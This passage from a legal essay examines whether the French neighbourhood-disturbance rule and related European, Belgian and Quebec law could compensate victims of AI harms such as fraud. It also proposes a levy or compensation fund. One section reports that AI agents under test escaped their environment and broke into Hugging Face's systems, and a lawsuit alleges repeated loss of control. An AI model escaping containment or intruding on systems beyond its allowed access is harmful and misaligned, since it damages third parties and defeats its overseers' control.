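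A second directive, Directive 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024, did become law and replaces the product liability rules of 1985. The Paris court of appeal explains the directive's effects in *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l'usage d'un système d'IA ?*, guidance for practitioners dated 1 June 2025. The definition of a product now includes software, and so AI systems. Courts can order the disclosure of evidence, and in specified situations they can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

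A person injured by a defective AI system can therefore claim compensation without proving fault. The claim covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but only individuals can bring it, so a company that loses money through a faulty system must find another legal basis. Under the directive's recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are also not enough on their own to support a claim. These are the main harms Balkin had in mind. A victim must also show a defect, or facts from which a court may presume one, but a model can do harm while working as intended.

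Métais (2024), in *Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, also objected that the Commission's draft would let a producer escape liability if nobody could have detected the defect when the product went into circulation, even though an AI system may develop unexpected behaviour later.

Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026. In France this means amending article 1245 of the Civil Code and the articles that follow it. France had not yet made those amendments when the Paris court of appeal issued its guidance in June 2025.

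### The routes open to victims in France

The Paris guidance is tentative because French courts did not yet have settled case law on AI. The court first rules out suing the AI system itself. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become legal persons, but European authorities have since abandoned the idea. The court then lists fault, liability for things, product liability and intellectual property infringement, but does not mention neighbourhood disturbance.

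A breach of the EU's AI Act can be enough to establish fault. The victim must still prove a direct and certain loss and a causal link, which is difficult when nobody can see how the system reached its result. The court suggests that judges could infer the link from strong indirect evidence, as the Cour de cassation allowed in the 2011 high-voltage line case.

French law compensates more kinds of loss than American negligence law. Under the general fault rule, financial and moral damage count in the same way as physical damage. Ramakrishnan's defrauded customer would therefore have a claim in France after proving the developer's fault. Balkin's job applicant would also have a claim after proving fault, but would have difficulty doing so because no employer had done anything wrong.

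Liability for things does not require fault, but the victim would have to show that the defendant controlled the AI system and that the system caused the damage. Since the business using a system may not control how it behaves, the court suggests dividing responsibility between that business and the provider. Métais doubts that this will be easy. Judges require the thing to have been abnormal and to have played an active part in the damage, and an abnormality in a complex algorithm may be hard to prove. A neighbour who complains of a disturbance has a simpler task in this respect, because the court assesses whether the effect was abnormal and does not need to examine the algorithm.

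Infringement claims mainly help authors and other rights holders. Companies may train models on protected works under an exception for text and data mining, but only if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. The court observes that companies often fail to meet these conditions. A model that merely imitates an author's style does not infringe copyright, though the author may be able to sue for unfair competition.

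Two French doctoral theses on AI and liability reach different conclusions, but neither gives the neighbourhood disturbance rule its own chapter or section. Simonyan (2021), in *Le droit face à l'intelligence artificielle*, considers fault unsuited to AI and no-fault liability mostly suitable, with chapters on liability for things and on special regimes. Vial (2022), in *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle et responsabilité civile*, finds the existing rules inadequate and drafts a separate statute that would sort AI systems by degree of autonomy, requiring a simple declaration for the least autonomous and official approval for the others.

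Little has been published on applying the rule to AI, and no French author appears to have published a worked-out proposal. Senator Bonnecarrère mentioned AI in the debate on codification but did not set out such a proposal. French writers may have passed over the rule because of its connection with land. Balkin avoided this difficulty by borrowing the reasoning behind nuisance without its connection with land.

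## Testing the French rule on AI harm

No French court appears to have applied the neighbourhood disturbance rule to an AI system, so any account of how it would apply has to rely on the text of article 1253 and on rulings about noise, smoke and water.

Two cases with invented numbers illustrate the difficulties. In the first, the cooling fans of a data centre that runs AI models disturb forty households next door. Each household loses €20,000, mostly in home value, for a total of €800,000. In the second, fraudsters use AI models to write convincing messages and imitate voices. Banks refund the direct victims and recover the money through higher charges, which cost two million households €5 each, or €10 million in total.

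The forty households have an ordinary claim under French law. The company running the data centre owns or rents the site, the noise reaches homes nearby, and a court could well find it abnormal, so the rule already covers harm from the AI industry's buildings. The two million households lose twelve and a half times as much in total as the forty do, and would almost certainly recover nothing.

The rule could offer them liability without proof of fault or defect. A model that drafts a fluent letter for someone posing as a bank is working as designed. If the developer took the usual precautions, a household would struggle to prove fault. The EU's product liability directive would not help either, since it requires a defect and does not cover purely financial loss. Under the neighbourhood rule, a court would look at the effect on the household rather than at fault or defect.

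Belgian law shows how this advantage can shrink. Belgium's Cour de cassation created a similar no-fault rule in 1960, which has been in article 3.101 of the Belgian Civil Code since September 2021. *La responsabilité du fait des troubles de voisinage* (Goffaux, 2022) explains that the disturbance must also be attributable to the defendant. In 2018 the Liège court of appeal excused the owners of a beech whose roots had affected the building next door because, until they were told, only someone with an engineer's knowledge could have foreseen this. The French owner of the poplars lost on similar facts. AI developers could make the Belgian owners' argument whenever a model behaved in a way nobody had predicted.

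### Neighbours without land

AI companies own or rent premises, so a court could probably fit them into the closed list in article 1253. The condition that the disturbance exceed the normal inconveniences of *neighbourhood* is harder to meet, because a household's exposure to AI fraud does not depend on how near it is to the developer's offices. Ménard's amendment to open up the list would have left this condition in place.

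Belgian courts have interpreted the term "neighbour" broadly. According to Goffaux, the neighbourhood extends as far as the nuisance does, as with smells carried by the wind or noise from an airport. But both parties must have a right to use a property, and an event on one property must directly affect the other.

Quebec's Civil Code does not list defendants. Article 976 requires neighbours to accept normal annoyances, depending on the nature or location of their land and on local custom. Arbour and Racine (2009), in *Itinéraires du trouble de voisinage dans l'espace normatif*, report one commentator's view that the article excludes personal behaviour such as smoking heavily or keeping a noisy dog. They think this view is too narrow, but their own broader reading still involves the use of property.

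An AI version of the rule would need a different link between the parties. One candidate is exposure, which would make a company liable to people its system affects even though they never agreed to deal with it. This would cover Balkin's rejected job applicants, but also almost everybody else. Distance would no longer limit the number of claimants, so the abnormality threshold would have to do so alone, and critics of public nuisance doubt that such a test can.

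### How much AI harm is normal?

A judge in a noise case can have the noise measured and compare the street with similar ones. No such comparison exists for AI-assisted fraud. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams is well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. A court could not tell what level of AI-assisted fraud is normal, or how much of the fraud would have happened without AI.

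Better data would not solve the whole problem, because what counts as normal depends on the claimant's surroundings. People who live near an airport have to tolerate more aircraft noise than others do. If judges applied the same reasoning to the internet, households would have to tolerate more AI-assisted fraud as it became more common. A fixed baseline, such as fraud losses in a particular year, would prevent this. A legislature or regulator should choose the year, because a judge has only one dispute to decide.

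Courts also apply the threshold to each claimant separately. If an AI system caused two million people to lose €5 each, every loss would count as a normal inconvenience, and nobody could recover under the rule despite total losses of €10 million. This approach makes sense between neighbours because they disturb each other, for example by mowing their lawns, and the small annoyances roughly cancel out. Households impose nothing comparable on AI developers, so the threshold would let a company keep the benefit of a harmful activity without compensating anyone, as long as each person's loss was small.

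The €5 figure is an average, however, and the same total could be spread less evenly. If the banks refused refunds and 2,000 households lost €5,000 each, the total would still be €10 million, but a court might find each loss abnormal. The obstacle would then be proving which model the criminals had used. A claim over diffuse harm can fail because each loss is too small or because nobody can trace it, and a lower threshold would help only with small losses.

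### Tracing the harm to a model

A victim of fraud may have only a message that any of a dozen models could have written. The criminal, the model's developer, the company that offered it through an app and someone who modified a downloadable version may all have contributed. Goffaux notes that the Belgian Cour de cassation has quashed several judgments on fire damage because the lower courts had not determined how the fire started. French judges can accept strong indirect evidence, which would help if a developer's records linked an account to the message, but not if the model ran on the criminal's own computer.

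Even if the victim could identify the developer, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the loss. The victim could reply that French law holds a landlord liable for disturbances a tenant causes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is in a similar position to a landlord, because it can watch for misuse and close accounts.

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like someone who has sold the house. In the 2022 case on leaking pipes, the buyers were liable although the leaks began before the sale. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, developers could reduce their liability by giving up control of their models, even where keeping control would make misuse easier to stop.

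### Prior activity and orders to stop

The prior-activity exception would be worse for AI victims than for neighbours. The date a claimant acquired a home has no obvious equivalent online. If courts used the date a claimant opened a bank account, someone who did so in 2027 would have no claim over a model lawfully on the market since 2024, while their parents, with older accounts, might. The exception would protect established developers against each new generation of customers, while a new competitor would face claims from everyone who already had an account.

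An update that made the disturbance worse would end the protection, as the baker's second compressor would. Developers update their models often, so courts would have to compare the harm before and after each update. Belgian law avoids most of this, because being there first does not normally create a right. According to Goffaux, judges give more weight to the character of the whole district, although in 1997 a judge in Ghent rejected a claim from a house buyer allergic to poplars that were already there.

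When harm is diffuse, an order to change the system would help more than compensation. If a court ordered a developer to stop its model from imitating real people's voices, all two million households would benefit, no matter who brought the case. The French limit on orders against officially authorised activities would matter if lawmakers introduced permits for AI models.

The Belgian code is more explicit about remedies. Under article 3.101, a judge can award money for the excessive disturbance, make the defendant pay for protective work on the neighbour's property, or order changes at the source. The judge can ban the disturbance only if doing so neither creates a new imbalance nor prevents normal use of the defendant's property. Belgian judges have had a school bell boxed in and a noisy dog kept indoors from 4 p.m. to 9 a.m. A similar order for AI would restrict one function of a model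 and leave the rest available.

Article 3.102 of the Belgian Civil Code allows a neighbour to ask for preventive measures against a serious risk before any disturbance occurs. French courts reached a similar result in cases about golf balls and straw, without a special article. In both countries, however, the risk must threaten a neighbour's property.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This case avoids two of the problems with fraud, because the source of the attack and its victim are known. The threshold would not be hard to meet either, since a single grave episode can be abnormal and no business has to tolerate a break-in. The prior-activity exception would not apply if the intrusion was unlawful.

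The neighbour relationship would still be missing. Belgian law adds a further obstacle. Its Cour de cassation held in 2016 that the rule covers disturbances from the use of a neighbouring property, but not a neighbour's intrusion into someone else's property, and a computer break-in looks more like an intrusion.

Hugging Face might not need a no-fault rule. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and much of the case is about carelessness. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If a French court accepted similar evidence, Hugging Face could sue for fault under article 1240.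 The neighbourhood rule would add something only if OpenAI had taken proper care and the agents had escaped anyway.

California is suing under its law against unfair business practices and the Civil Code's provision on ending a public nuisance. The state wants a court order to end the nuisance, an injunction and civil penalties. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first part of that reply would be a poor defence under the French rule, because the threshold for liability depends on what neighbours must tolerate, and a problem common to a whole industry can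 still exceed it.

Public nuisance lets California argue about more than the damage to one company. Bonta objects that everyone who relies on connected computers has to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. Balkin similarly complains about firms that shift their costs onto others. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under the French rulings on risk, that record might show that another escape was highly likely, but it would not show that any particular claimant was likely to be the next victim. The resident beside the golf course could show that kind of personal risk.

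### Group actions in Quebec and France

Arbour and Racine start from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that neighbours can settle such conflicts by bargaining if it takes little time and money. Forty households could negotiate with a data centre over soundproofing, but two million cannot negotiate with every AI developer. None of them would sue over €5 either, so somebody would have to act for all of them.

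Quebec has combined a no-fault neighbourhood claim with a class action. Residents of Beauport, now part of Quebec City, sued over dust, smells and noise from a cement plant, and the trial court awarded C$15 million. The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. It ruled that residents could not bring such claims as a class action and that only landowners could take part, according to Ecojustice's *Supreme Court upholds right to launch environmental class action lawsuits*. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the award in *St. Lawrence Cement Inc. v. Barrette* (2008) and accepted that article 976 creates liability without fault.

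Some awards were fairly small. Saxe (2008), in *St. Lawrence Cement must pay millions for no-fault class-action damages*, reports awards of between C$935 and C$11,000 per adult for six years of disturbance, so the lowest came to about C$156 a year. The trial court had set the amounts by averaging, which was disputed on appeal. A claim can therefore succeed even when the loss is modest, and a court need not calculate each person's loss separately. But the evidence showed that the residents had suffered considerable annoyance. The class action made it affordable for them to sue, but would not have helped people whose annoyance was tolerable.

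A&O Shearman's *French Class action reform* explains that a French law of 30 April 2025 replaced five group action regimes with a single one for actions brought from 2 May. Approved bodies can sue to stop a breach or to obtain compensation. Dalloz actualité's *Loi n° 2025-391 du 30 avril 2025* (2025) reproduces a provision under which the public prosecutor can also sue to stop a breach. The Global Legal Post adds that outside investors may fund these actions, subject to safeguards for the claimant's independence.

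A no-fault claim is difficult to bring as a group action because it must show a *manquement*, or breach of duty. *Une nouvelle génération d'action de groupe en droit du travail* (2026) identifies such a breach as the common basis of every French group action. Article 1253 makes people liable for a disturbance but does not expressly forbid them to cause one. A court could still find a breach by relying on the older principle that no one may cause another an abnormal disturbance, since violating that prohibition would be a breach. The Belgian article would fit better because it requires neighbours not to cause excessive disturbances.

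The same French law created a civil fine for businesses whose deliberate wrongdoing harms many people. According to Gide's *Nouveau régime de l'action de groupe en France* (2025), the fine can reach five times the profit for a company, and insurance cannot cover it. A fine suits small losses because nobody has to distribute €5 to each household. But it would not apply to careful developers, against whom a no-fault rule would be most useful.

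### An AI version and the alternative of a fund

A workable AI version would still make a company pay for abnormal harm even if it was careful, but would change most of the other rules. Exposure to the system would replace proximity. A regulator would set a baseline, and courts would apply the abnormality threshold to the total harm across the population. If nobody could identify which model caused the harm, developers would pay according to their share of the relevant use. Courts would treat whether the activity came first as one circumstance among others, and a public body could sue without proving a breach.

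Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regulator set the baseline for AI-assisted fraud at €6 million a year and actual losses were €10 million. Developers would together owe €4 million, following the Belgian principle of compensating only the excess. A developer with a quarter of the relevant use would owe €1 million. This looks more like a levy than a dispute between neighbours. One clear weakness is that a developer that prevented most misuse would pay as much as an equally popular one that prevented none. The formula would have to reward prevention, which would bring back some of the questions about care that a no-fault rule avoids.

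Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability would also apply, since developers would pay for harm to strangers without being paid for the benefits. This is a reason to keep such a rule narrow. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different AI harms call for different rules, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation. On that approach, an AI disturbance rule would cover harms that fault and product liability miss, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably not be among them.

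If the result is close to a levy, lawmakers could set up a compensation fund directly. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for models in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. In nuclear law, victims claim against the reactor's operator, who is liable without fault and must carry insurance. The Paris Convention combines private insurance and public money in layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

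With a fund, victims would not have to identify the model that harmed them. They would still have to show that AI was involved, and Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A fund would also work better for the 2,000 households that lost €5,000 each than for the two million that lost €5 each. If each claim cost €10 to process, paying the two million households their €10 million would cost another €20 million. The fund would do more good by spending the money on preventing fraud.

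Tran's main worry is who would pay. If taxpayers guaranteed the fund, the public would bear the losses while AI companies kept the profits. Nuclear law makes one company liable for all the damage, which is also harder to do with AI. A reactor operator is usually large and easy to identify, whereas the company closest to an AI victim may be a start-up that built an app on someone else's model. Private insurance works best where insurers can identify the victims and estimate the losses, as with the forty households, who can already sue.

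Systemic harm is the hardest case for a fund as well. Tran gives the example of AI gradually making shared sources of information less reliable, and argues that governments and companies both have reasons to underinvest in preventing such harm. A fund could pay for research or public-interest journalism, but it could not compensate victims, because nobody could work out who had lost what.
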